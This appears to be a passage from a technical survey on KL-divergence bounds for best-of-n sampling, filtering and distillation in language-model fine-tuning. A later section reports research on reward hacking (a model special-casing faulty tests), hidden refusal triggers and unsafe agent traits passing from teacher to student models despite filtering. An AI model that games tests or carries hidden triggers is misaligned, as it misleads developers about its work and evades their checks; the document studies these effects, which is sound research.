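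The estimator was tested on Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned Google model, with four hand-picked prompts. For questions such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula already overestimated the KL divergence at about 20 draws. The result was similar whether the score rewarded likely responses or short ones.

A prompt with few likely answers contributes little divergence at any n, provided that one of the likely answers scores highest. If the model already gives the highest-scoring answer 95% of the time, the divergence is at most about 0.05 nats for any number of draws. But if the model has two possible answers and gives the worse one 95% of the time, the limit is log 20, or 3.0 nats. Best-of-eight then reaches 0.40 nats, and more draws increase it further.

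The divergence can also level off and then rise again as n grows. In an example constructed by Beirami and colleagues, the best response has probability 1 in 10,000 and four others share the rest equally. The divergence stays near log 4, or 1.39 nats, once the draws nearly always include the best of the four common responses. It rises again only as n approaches 10,000 and the rare response begins to appear.

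The average KL divergence over a dataset therefore depends on the mix of prompts. If half of the prompts are open-ended and half have a top-scoring answer with 95% probability, best-of-ten averages at most about 0.73 nats per prompt. A calculation from n alone would give 1.40 nats.

### Threshold filtering moves further

If a fraction q of the responses pass, threshold filtering has a KL divergence of exactly log(1/q), whether or not the scores are continuous. This follows from the calculation in the first section for a policy restricted to one set of responses.

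Filtering at a pass rate of 1/8 gives a KL divergence of 2.08 nats, against 1.20 for best-of-eight. Both procedures use eight draws on average for each response they keep. Filtering diverges more because it keeps sampling until a draw lands in the top eighth. Best-of-eight returns its best draw even when none is in the top eighth, which happens 34% of the time. For large n, filtering at a pass rate of 1/n gives a KL divergence almost exactly one nat higher than best-of-n.

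The pass rate q varies by prompt, and pooling prompts can give a misleading figure. In the earlier dataset, half of the prompts have a pass rate of 90% and half have 5%. The pooled pass rate of 47.5% would give a divergence of 0.74 nats, but the average of log(1/q) over prompts is about twice that, 1.55 nats. Weighting prompts by the number of training examples they supply lowers the average to 0.26 nats, because the hard prompts supply so few.

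Beirami and colleagues found a simple way to estimate the divergence without knowing q. Suppose the developer draws responses to a prompt until one passes, and the first pass comes on draw M. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) then equals log(1/q) on average. A pass on the first draw gives an estimate of zero, and a pass on the fourth gives 1.83 nats. The estimate from one prompt is very noisy, but an average over thousands would be useful. The developer would need to keep drawing until every prompt has a pass, because dropping those with none in the first ten draws would bias the average downwards.

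### Noisy raters and selection at every step

The best-of-n bound holds even though human raters are not perfectly consistent. The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which states that applying the same operation, even a random one, to draws from two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them.

Suppose the rater's score for each response includes some independent random error, and pair each response with its noisy score. Selecting the pair with the highest noisy score is ordinary best-of-n applied to pairs. If the noise is continuous, the divergence between selected and unselected pairs is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. By the data processing inequality, discarding the scores cannot increase the divergence, so this value is an upper bound for the responses alone. Their divergence is zero if the rater chooses at random. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees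 for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, used data processing in a similar way to extend the bound to tied scores and infinite sets of responses.

The bound holds even if the rater's judgment of one response depends on the others shown with it. Under any rule for choosing among n draws, the probability of returning a response from a given set is at most the probability that the draws include a response from that set. Best-of-n reaches this maximum for every set that contains all responses above some score, so no other rule can produce a larger divergence. A developer who knows only that somebody chose one of ten independent draws can conclude that the choice added at most 1.40 nats.

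That bound applies to a single choice per response. Some procedures instead generate a response in blocks, drawing n candidates for each block and keeping the best before continuing. The log-ratio of the whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its blocks, and each choice adds at most log n − (n − 1)/n on average, so the bound for T blocks is T times as large. Beirami and colleagues prove this for responses of varying length, with the expected number of blocks in place of T.

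Choosing among four candidates at each of ten blocks can produce up to 6.4 nats of KL divergence, compared with at most 0.64 for choosing among four complete responses. Best-of-n on complete responses would need an n of roughly 1,600 to reach 6.4 nats, even though the blockwise procedure generates only about four responses' worth of text. Blockwise selection is a simple form of tree search, so for data produced by search, the number of candidates per step greatly understates how much selection is possible.

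### Other measures of the same change

KL divergence averages the log-ratio, so it can be small even when a few responses become much more likely. The maximum density ratio measures the largest such increase, and under best-of-n it is at most n. If π₀ produces a harmful response with probability one in a million, best-of-ten produces it with probability at most one in 100,000.

Unlike a small n, an equal KL budget can't rule out heavy use of a rare exploit. A policy could produce that one-in-a-million response 10% of the time and otherwise behave like π₀, with a divergence of about 1.06 nats. This is less than best-of-ten's 1.40, even though the response is 100,000 times as likely as under π₀.

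Mroueh derived bounds for several other measures. Rényi divergences are a family that includes KL divergence at order 1 and gives more weight to large density ratios at higher orders. For order α, the best-of-n bound is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\frac{n^\alpha}{\alpha(n-1)+1}$$

As α goes to infinity, this approaches log n, the logarithm of the maximum density ratio. In the reverse direction, the KL divergence of π₀ from the best-of-n distribution is at most n − 1 − log n. All these bounds are exact for continuous scores.

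| Measure | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.19 | 1.40 | 3.17 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) | 0.29 | 1.66 | 3.47 |
| Log of maximum density ratio (nats) | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.16 |
| KL divergence in the reverse direction (nats) | 0.31 | 6.70 | 58.84 |
| Total variation distance | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Total variation distance is the share of probability that moves from some responses to others. The reverse divergence grows so quickly because best-of-n almost stops producing low-scoring responses. A response in the bottom tenth of π₀'s output has almost no chance of being the best of 64. With threshold filtering, the reverse divergence is infinite because failing responses have zero probability, but the Rényi divergence is log(1/q) at every positive order.

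### Win rate and near-optimality

The win rate of best-of-n against a single draw from π₀ is n/(n + 1) for continuous scores. Each of the n + 1 draws, including the opponent's, is equally likely to score highest, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Best-of-four wins 80% of the time and best-of-ten wins 91%. If a tie counts as half a win, ties can only lower the rate. In the example with two equally likely outputs, the win rate never rises above 75%.

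Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which policy has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. A response's chance of beating a random draw from π₀ is its quantile u, so a policy's win rate is its average u. Maximizing the win rate under a KL limit is the KL-regularized problem from the first section, with u as the reward. The solution multiplies each response's probability under π₀ by a factor proportional to exp(cu), where c is larger for a higher KL limit.

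Best-of-n instead multiplies a response's probability under π₀ by n uⁿ⁻¹. Both factors increase smoothly with u and produce very similar results. The difference is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimal policy with the same divergence wins about 67.6%. Best-of-n therefore achieves its win rate with very nearly the smallest possible KL divergence from π₀.

Threshold filtering needs more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same win rate. Its win rate is 1 − q/2, where q is the pass rate, so matching best-of-eight's 89% requires a pass rate of 2/9 and a divergence of 1.50 nats, compared with 1.20 for best-of-eight. Beirami and colleagues point out that filtering raises the reward more effectively for a given number of draws, so the better choice depends on whether computation or divergence matters more.

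The theorem also gives the minimum divergence for a given win rate. If a fine-tuned model wins 90% of comparisons with its pretrained model on some proxy, its equivalent n is 9 and its divergence must be at least about 1.3 nats. The divergence may be much larger, because changes that don't affect the proxy add to it without raising the win rate. This probably explains part of the difference that Stiennon and colleagues saw between PPO and best-of-n. Gui and colleagues also found that measured KL corresponded poorly to changes readers would notice. For example, response length varied a good deal between models in ways the KL estimates did not reflect.

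Results about average reward support the same conclusion. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that best-of-n approaches the optimal KL-constrained policy as responses grow longer, with n equal to the exponential of the KL budget. The proof assumes that the model chooses each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens, so it applies only loosely to real models.

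Mroueh shows that if scores under π₀ have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, any policy with divergence KL can raise the average score by at most σ√(2 KL). For best-of-ten this limit is 1.67σ, and with normally distributed scores the actual gain is 1.54σ. Another method could therefore raise the proxy score only slightly more than best-of-n at the same divergence. These results don't cover the true objective, and a method that optimizes a flawed proxy efficiently is also efficient at finding the proxy's flaws.

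### Soft best-of-n

One way to limit the damage from a flawed proxy is to select responses less strictly by their scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studied soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the response's score. At λ = 0, each response is equally likely to be picked, so the result is an ordinary sample from π₀. As λ grows, the procedure approaches best-of-n.

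For scores between 0 and R, they prove that the divergence is at most

$$\log\frac{n}{1+(n-1)e^{-\lambda R}}$$

With ten draws and λR = 1, the bound is 0.84 nats. As λ grows, it approaches log n, which is higher than the usual formula by (n − 1)/n. The usual formula also applies, because soft best-of-n is equivalent to adding a particular kind of independent random noise to each scaled score and choosing the highest, which makes it another case of best-of-n with a noisy rater. A developer can calculate both bounds and use the lower one.

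Aminian and colleagues tested the procedure with OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on prompts from a dataset designed to expose unsafe behaviour. A separate language model scored the true quality of the responses. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and smoothing reduced the decline. Their theory predicts that less smoothing is better when the reward model is perfect.

### Which model the distance starts from

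All these figures measure distance from π₀, the model that produced the draws. They equal the distance from the pretrained model only if the draws came from it. For Llama 3, choosing among 10 to 30 responses in a round corresponds to a distance of at most 1.40 to 2.43 nats from the checkpoint that generated them. The distances from successive rounds do not generally add up to the total distance from the pretrained model.

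The sampling settings are also part of π₀. If a developer draws responses at a low temperature or with a system prompt, the formula measures distance from the model under those conditions. The formula describes only the selected responses, not a model fine-tuned on them.

The value of n is even less informative when one model learns from another's answers, as the smaller Llama 2 models did from the largest. The formula limits only how far selection moved those answers from the largest model's usual output, not how far they are from the smaller models' usual output.

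## What fine-tuning on selected samples transfers

A reference model trained on best-of-n responses (the student) may move a shorter distance than the formula gives for those responses, or a much longer one.

### How much there is to learn

As with filtered samples, a flexible enough student with unlimited data would match the best-of-n distribution exactly, so a single draw from it would be as good as the best of n from the source. This is hard with finite data because selection accounts for very little of the training loss, which is the average of −log π(y) over the selected responses. A student that starts as a copy of the source π₀ can reduce this loss by at most KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π₀), or 1.20 nats per response for best-of-eight. If the source's loss is 1 nat per token, a 100-token response has a loss of 100 nats. Perfect imitation removes about 1% of that, and the rest comes from the ordinary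 unpredictability of text.

The same limit helps detect memorization. If the average loss on the training responses falls by 5 nats, at least 3.8 nats of that improvement cannot carry over to new best-of-eight responses, because no model could predict them that well.

### Students that fall short

Gui and colleagues tested this kind of training on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, on the preferred response from each pair in two public datasets, so their reference models were already trained to imitate selected text. They then drew eight responses to each prompt from the reference model, ranked them with a reward model, and fine-tuned the reference model on the top-ranked responses.

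The students improved only marginally on the reference, although best-of-eight sampling beats the reference in 89% of comparisons. Gui and colleagues attribute the small improvement to inefficient use of data. They also used a very low learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a higher rate or longer training might have narrowed the gap.

Plain fine-tuning ignores the seven losing responses, which carry much more information about the target. Best-of-eight raises the log-probability of its winner by 1.20 nats on average, but lowers that of the worst of the eight by about 17. For continuous scores, Gui and colleagues prove that the average gap between these two changes is

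$$(n-1)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\right)$$

which is 18.2 nats for n = 8. They added a second loss term that trains the student to reproduce this gap. Used alone, the second term has a flaw, because the student can lower the probability of both responses as long as it lowers the worse one more. The lost probability has to go somewhere, and in practice much of it went to very long responses. Keeping the ordinary SFT term prevents this by holding up the probability of the winners.

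The combined method, BoNBoN, came close to best-of-eight in both win rate and response length. Gui and colleagues compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO) and a variant called IPO, which train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. When those methods reached similar win rates, they nearly doubled the average response length, and the KL estimates did not reflect this change. The same reward model ranked the training data and determined all the win rates, so the experiment measured gains on the proxy, not on an independent standard of quality.

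### Students that go too far

In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) found a different problem with the same training method. Their reference was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews, and their reward was a classifier's probability that a review was positive. They trained students on best-of-n samples for 16 values of n between 10 and 600, with two random seeds for each. For the reward they gained, the students diverged further from the reference than models trained by other methods did.

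The two results are compatible, because a student can gain little reward and still move far from the source. Maximum likelihood mainly penalizes a student for giving too little probability to the selected responses, and is much less sensitive to what else the student produces. Suppose a student reproduces best-of-eight 95% of the time and otherwise writes odd 100-token responses with an average log-ratio to the source of 200 nats, or 2 nats per token. These odd responses raise the training loss by only 0.05 nats, but increase the student's divergence from the source from 1.20 nats to about 11 nats.

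Long training on few examples can add much more divergence. If the data contain one response y per prompt and the student learns to reproduce it every time, its divergence from π₀ on that prompt is −log π₀(y). In the earlier example that is 100 nats, whether y was the best of eight samples or one picked at random. InstructGPT's 16 epochs of supervised training may have added some divergence this way.

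Low-temperature sampling can have a similar effect without memorization. A student trained on these samples learns a sharper distribution than the source has at temperature 1, even if nobody scores the samples. Amini and colleagues did not separate these causes, so their result doesn't show how much of the excess came from memorization.

### Training towards best-of-n directly

Plain SFT never evaluates the student's own responses, but methods proposed by two research groups in 2024 do. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues observe in *BOND* (2024) that best-of-n is the solution to a KL-regularized problem. Best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the response's quantile. This factor equals exp((n − 1) log u), so the reward is log u and the KL coefficient β is 1/(n − 1).

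The logarithm makes this reward steepest at low percentiles. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median adds 3.9 units of reward, while moving from the median to the top adds only 0.7. Best-of-n therefore trains a student more strongly to avoid bad responses than to find exceptional ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes best-of-n more robust to errors in the reward model.

To use the reward, they must first estimate u. They draw several responses to the same prompt from the reference model (16 in their main experiments) and calculate the share that score no higher than the response in question.

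Training a student to imitate best-of-n requires choosing which direction of KL divergence to minimize. The forward direction, KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π), averages over best-of-n samples and gives ordinary SFT. The backward direction, KL(π‖π⁽ⁿ⁾), averages over the student's own responses and leads to reinforcement learning with log u as the reward. This direction discourages responses that best-of-n would rarely return, but it can make the student concentrate on a few outputs. BOND minimizes a weighted average of the two, known as the Jeffreys divergence.

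Sessa and colleagues compared these options on news summarization with n = 8. Training with equal weights on the forward and backward divergences reduced both, and the student reached about the same reward quantiles as with the backward divergence alone. Training with the forward divergence alone gave lower reward, which agrees with the marginal gains that Gui and colleagues saw from SFT.

BOND's final step is iteration, which avoids having to choose a large n at the start. Applying best-of-n to a model that already follows a best-of-n distribution gives best-of-n², so three rounds of best-of-two are equivalent to best-of-eight. BOND trains the student towards the best-of-two or best-of-four distribution of an "anchor" model, replaces the anchor with the current student, and repeats. In the experiments, runs with a fixed n of 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving, starting with the smallest n, while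 the iterative runs kept gaining reward. Both kinds of run had essentially the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the original reference.

J-BOND, a version that uses less compute, draws only one response from the student and two from the anchor for each prompt. The student's response gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses, and zero otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4 = log 0.5, the same as under the exact reward.

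In J-BOND, the anchor's weights are a moving average of the student's weights. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the moving average gave the same reward as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, with significantly less divergence from the original reference. J-BOND also had a better trade-off between reward and KL than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, at four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. The student's divergence from the original reference grew steadily during training, so the final distance depended on when the researchers stopped. Google used J-BOND for released models including Gemma 1.1.

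Amini and colleagues' method, variational best-of-n (vBoN), uses only the backward direction. They estimate quantiles in advance from 200 reference responses per prompt, then train with PPO. The score distribution estimated from five responses differed significantly from a 600-response estimate for about 6% of prompts, while an estimate from 250 responses did not differ significantly for any.

The student can be trained toward a higher n without any more samples from the reference, but the quantile estimates become less useful. Half of best-of-512 winners rank in the top 0.14% of responses, and 200 samples are too few to reliably distinguish responses within that group. Sessa and colleagues also warn that a large n magnifies errors in these estimates.

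On film reviews, Amini and colleagues identified the trained models on the Pareto front, where no other trained model had both a better score and a lower KL divergence. The table gives each method's share of the models on the front.

| Method | Win rate against KL | Average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
| vBoN | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with the usual reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

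BoNBoN did much worse here than in Gui and colleagues' experiments, so its success may depend on the task or the training settings. Ordinary best-of-n sampling still beat every trained model.

Amini and colleagues also tested summarization with n = 100, for which the formula gives 3.6 nats. They scored the results with a larger reward model that they had not used in training. vBoN scored higher than PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and about the same at 0.75 and 1. It fell short of its target, best-of-100 sampling, which scored highest overall.

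The comparison with PPO was only approximate. It used β = 0.05, which corresponds to n = 21 under the paper's conversion, but that conversion assumes a log-quantile reward, which ordinary PPO does not use. At the higher temperatures, DPO and BoNBoN fell to about the reference model's average reward or below it. Low-temperature results alone would have made them look much closer to best-of-n than they were at temperature 1, which samples from the distribution as trained.

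### Responses from another model

So far, the model that produced the responses was also the student's starting point. Llama 2's smaller chat models instead learned from answers by the 70-billion-parameter model. Let π_T be such a teacher and π_S the student's pretrained model. The divergence of the teacher's best-of-n responses from the student's pretrained model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T^{(n)}\|\pi_S)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T^{(n)}\|\pi_T)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_T^{(n)}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_S(y)}\right]$$

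The first term is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.40 nats for the best of ten. The second term depends on how differently the two models write, and n places no useful limit on it. If it averages 0.1 nats per token, a 300-token response contributes 30 nats. With n = 1 there is no selection, so the first term is zero, but the second remains.

The second term includes the teacher's earlier optimization. If reinforcement learning has already multiplied the probabilities of the teacher's responses by exp(r/β), even a random sample of those responses reflects the reweighting. A student that fits the sample well acquires the result of that optimization even if no one selected responses when building the dataset. DeepSeek-R1's second supervised stage worked partly this way.

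### Traits that pass through a filter

Several experiments have tested whether filtering a teacher's responses keeps its unwanted traits from passing to a student. Researchers gave a teacher a trait, removed visible signs of it from the data, and checked whether a student trained on the rest acquired it. Because they usually created the trait with a system prompt, their results are only indirect evidence about habits that a teacher acquires by optimizing against a reward model.

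The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A teacher model receives a system prompt telling it to love, for example, cats, and then continues sequences of numbers. The researchers remove every completion that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the system prompt, and ask it about its favourite animal. The student sometimes names the teacher's favourite far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but only for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

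Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models, mostly with 10,000 number sequences per dataset and six random seeds. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The rank determines how complex this addition can be. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on whether the student's system prompt was the same in training and evaluation. The table shows how often Qwen students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves after training. The rate before training was 8.9%.

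| Training prompt | Evaluation prompt | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen default | Qwen default | 9.1% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen default | None | 12.0% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | "You are ChatGPT" | 95.7% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | Qwen default | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and the researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and specific to LoRA. A developer who updates all the weights may therefore face little risk from it. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service, so it is unclear whether this explanation applies to the GPT models.

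Other 2026 work has improved the controls and tested more kinds of traits. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) covers preferences for actors and politicians as well as animals, and uses chess moves as an alternative to numbers. For each model family, the researchers trained a control student the same way on completions from an unprompted model. This separates the effect of the teacher's trait from the effect of fine-tuning on numbers or chess moves. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) uses a similar control and varies the number of distinct examples that pass the filter, instead of repeating a small set.

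*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) compares training on sampled text with training on the teacher's full probabilities for each token. Behaviour associated with a benchmark passed to the student both ways, even when the text consisted only of numbers. A hidden trigger that made the teacher refuse requests passed weakly or not at all through sampled text, but could transfer substantially through the full probabilities. If a trigger never occurs in the prompts, the sampled text contains little evidence of the behaviour it causes. Filtered samples may therefore pass on a teacher's general behaviour more readily than its rare, conditional behaviour.

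A more ordinary explanation is that filters often check only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment with coding problems. GPT-4o-mini solved the problems under a system prompt that encouraged it to "hack" the tests, for example by writing a special case to satisfy a faulty test. The researchers used best-of-ten sampling to favour honest solutions and then filtered out the remaining hacks, which left 146 examples. Fine-tuning on these examples without the system prompt could still make a model hack more often than before.

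The solutions were honest, but much of the reasoning was about the tests. According to the researchers' replies under *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, the model mentioned a test case in 50% of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32% and identified a test as incorrect in 20%. An automatic judge had missed two or three hacks, which the researchers found by hand and removed. They had seen the effect earlier in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. They had not yet tried training on the answers without the reasoning, which would help show how much the reasoning mattered.

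The same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, which had hacked often before training. In every model, removing the system prompt during training led to more hacking than keeping it. Because the effect appeared in different base models, the researchers concluded that it was not purely subliminal. The teacher was the prompted model, so the 1.40-nat limit on divergence for best-of-ten does not apply to divergence from the unprompted model.

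The filter could also carry information through which prompts it keeps in the dataset. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) investigated this possibility with agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using software tools. Students became less safe after training on records of a biased teacher's work, even though the researchers had filtered out visibly unsafe behaviour. The teacher's plans were 9 to 14 words long, compared with about 65 for the base model's. Style alone did not explain the transfer, because control teachers wrote in the same style and their students stayed near the baseline in the multi-step setting.

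In eight of ten conditions, students showed more of the trait when the filter had removed more of the data. This pattern could be due to chance (p = 0.109) or to differences between teachers, since the filter would remove more examples from teachers with a stronger trait. The trait still transferred in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the data, so transfer did not require heavy filtering. But if the choice of surviving prompts does carry part of the trait, a developer could inspect every remaining example, find nothing wrong, and still pass the trait on.

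## How selection before and after the reference combines

Adding the uncounted divergence of a reference model to the KL divergence from later training gives the exact total divergence only in special cases. When both stages favour the same responses, the sum is too low, sometimes by less than a nat and sometimes by more than half of the true total.

### An identity for three models

Let B be the pretrained (base) model, S the supervised reference and P the final policy. For any response, log(P/B) equals log(P/S) + log(S/B). Averaged over responses drawn from P, the left side is KL(P‖B) and the first term on the right is KL(P‖S), the divergence that the developer counts. The second term does not average to KL(S‖B), because that divergence is an average over responses from S. Correcting for this gives

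$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|B)=\mathrm{KL}(P\|S)+\mathrm{KL}(S\|B)+\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\log\frac{S}{B}\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\log\frac{S}{B}\Big]\Big)$$

The difference in brackets, which we can call the overlap, is positive when later training moves probability towards the responses that earlier training had boosted most. In the two-response example from the first section, two rounds of the same optimization measured 0.37 and 0.07 nats, but together they moved the policy 0.63 nats. The overlap is the 0.19 nats by which this total exceeds the sum of the two rounds.

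The overlap is zero if earlier training multiplied the probability of every response the reference can still produce by the same factor. Threshold filtering does this if the model imitates the filtered responses perfectly. A filter with a 10% pass rate makes every passing response ten times as likely, so it adds 2.30 nats to whatever later training adds. The overlap is negative when later training undoes earlier changes, for example when supervised examples favour long answers and the reward model favours short ones. In the extreme case, later training returns the policy to the pretrained model, and the total is zero even though both stages had a positive divergence.

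If the reference is the optimum of a KL-regularized problem with reward r and coefficient β, then log(S/B) is r/β plus a constant. The overlap is the further gain in average r during later training, divided by β. If later training does not change the average of r, the two divergences add exactly. Yang and colleagues use a relation of this kind to show that any model with the same KL budget as the optimal one and nearly the same expected reward must also be close to the optimal one in KL divergence.

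### Repeated best-of-n

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the pretrained model on best-of-n responses, the fine-tuned model reproduces their distribution perfectly, and the developer then applies best-of-m to it, using the same score to rank responses. Each of the m candidates is already the best of n independent draws, so the selected response is the best of nm draws from the pretrained model. Sessa and colleagues use this rule with the same n in each round.

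For continuous scores, the total divergence is therefore log(nm) − 1 + 1/(nm). Subtracting the usual formula for each stage leaves an overlap of

$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)$$

which is always less than 1 nat. With n = m = 10, the developer counts 1.40 nats and leaves 1.40 uncounted, but the total is 3.62 nats, not 2.81. If scores under the pretrained model follow a normal distribution, the first best-of-ten raises the average by 1.54 standard deviations, and the second brings the total rise to 2.51.

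A similar limit applies whatever method the developer uses after the reference. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so log(S/B) never exceeds log n, and neither does its average over the final policy's responses. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|B)\le \mathrm{KL}(P\|S)+\log n$$

If the reference perfectly imitates best-of-ten and reinforcement learning then adds 10 nats, the final policy is at most 12.3 nats from the pretrained model. This bound holds even if reinforcement learning uses a different score from the best-of-ten selection, and even if some scores are tied.

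Ties break the rule that the overlap stays below 1 nat. Take a pass-or-fail score that 1% of the pretrained model's responses pass. Best-of-30 raises the pass rate to 26%, with a true divergence of 0.63 nats. A second best-of-30 raises it to almost 100%, with a divergence of 1.34 nats from the first round's result. These sum to 1.98 nats, but the final model is 4.60 nats from the pretrained model. The first round's divergence is small because most of its selected responses still fail. But that round makes a passing response 26 times as likely, and after the second round nearly every response passes.

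### Repeated reweighting

When a developer applies the exponential reweighting of KL-regularized reinforcement learning twice, the exponents add, as with the reference resets in the first section. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes how researchers use the same property to combine separately learned requirements, such as that a robot's path be plausible and that it reach a given destination.

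Suppose rewards under the pretrained model are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the probabilities by exp(λr), where r is the reward, gives another normal distribution with mean λ and the same standard deviation. Its KL divergence from the pretrained model is λ²/2. A second multiplication by exp(μr) moves the mean to λ + μ, so the total divergence is (λ + μ)²/2. The square roots of the divergences therefore add:

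$$\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|B)}=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(S\|B)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\|S)}$$

An uncounted divergence of 2 nats corresponds to a rise of 2 standard deviations in average reward, and a counted divergence of 8 nats corresponds to a rise of 4. The total rise is 6 standard deviations, which corresponds to a divergence of 18 nats. The table compares this result with the one for repeated best-of-n.

| Uncounted (nats) | Counted (nats) | Simple sum | Total, repeated best-of-n | Total, repeated reweighting |
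|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.81 | 3.62 | 5.61 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 11.8 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 | 10.9 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 11.0 | 20 |

These totals assume that both stages use the same score. If the two rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ across the pretrained model's responses to a prompt, the overlap under reweighting is 2ρ times the square root of the product of the two divergences. For divergences of 2 and 8 nats, the total is 18 nats when the correlation is 1, 14 when it is 0.5, and 10, the simple sum, when it is 0. Two reward models trained on the same raters' judgments probably correlate strongly, while a style grader and an arithmetic checker may hardly correlate.

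### Why the two rules differ

Best-of-n reduces the variation in scores. With normal scores, the winners of best-of-ten have a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for single draws, so a second best-of-ten has less variation to select from and raises the average by only 0.97. Reweighting, by contrast, shifts a normal distribution without narrowing it, so the second stage can raise the reward as easily as the first did. In doing so, it shifts probability towards responses whose probability the first stage had already multiplied by very large factors.

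The difference depends on the shape of the reward distribution as well as the method. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that best-of-n and exponential reweighting produce exactly the same distribution when rewards have a maximum and their distance below it is exponentially distributed. In that case, reweighting narrows the distribution, as best-of-n does. With finitely many equally likely responses, the match is approximate, but the gap shrinks to zero as the number of responses grows.

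Real rewards cannot stay normally distributed at arbitrarily high scores. In a normal distribution, only about one response in a billion scores 6 or more standard deviations above the average. Such responses may not exist, or the reward model may give them all similar scores. In either case, the variation in scores shrinks during optimization, and the total falls below the square-root rule's prediction.

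If the reference imitates a single round of best-of-n, the total divergence is at most the counted divergence plus log n, which rules out the large totals in the table's last column. Those totals are more plausible when the earlier stage was itself reinforcement learning. This is the case when the reference was reset to a recent policy, or when it is an SFT model that imitated a teacher from near the end of a long reinforcement-learning run, as in DeepSeek-R1's second supervised stage.

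### The overoptimization curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how the true objective rises and then falls as KL divergence grows. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard. Its scores determined the labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always marked as preferred. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and held out the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

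With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted two formulas to the gold score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula from data with n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted new results well for n up to 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher gold scores. The 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one gained less from optimization.

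Individual results vary a good deal around the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy model returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model much lower. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, which had the highest proxy and gold scores of all the examples shown.

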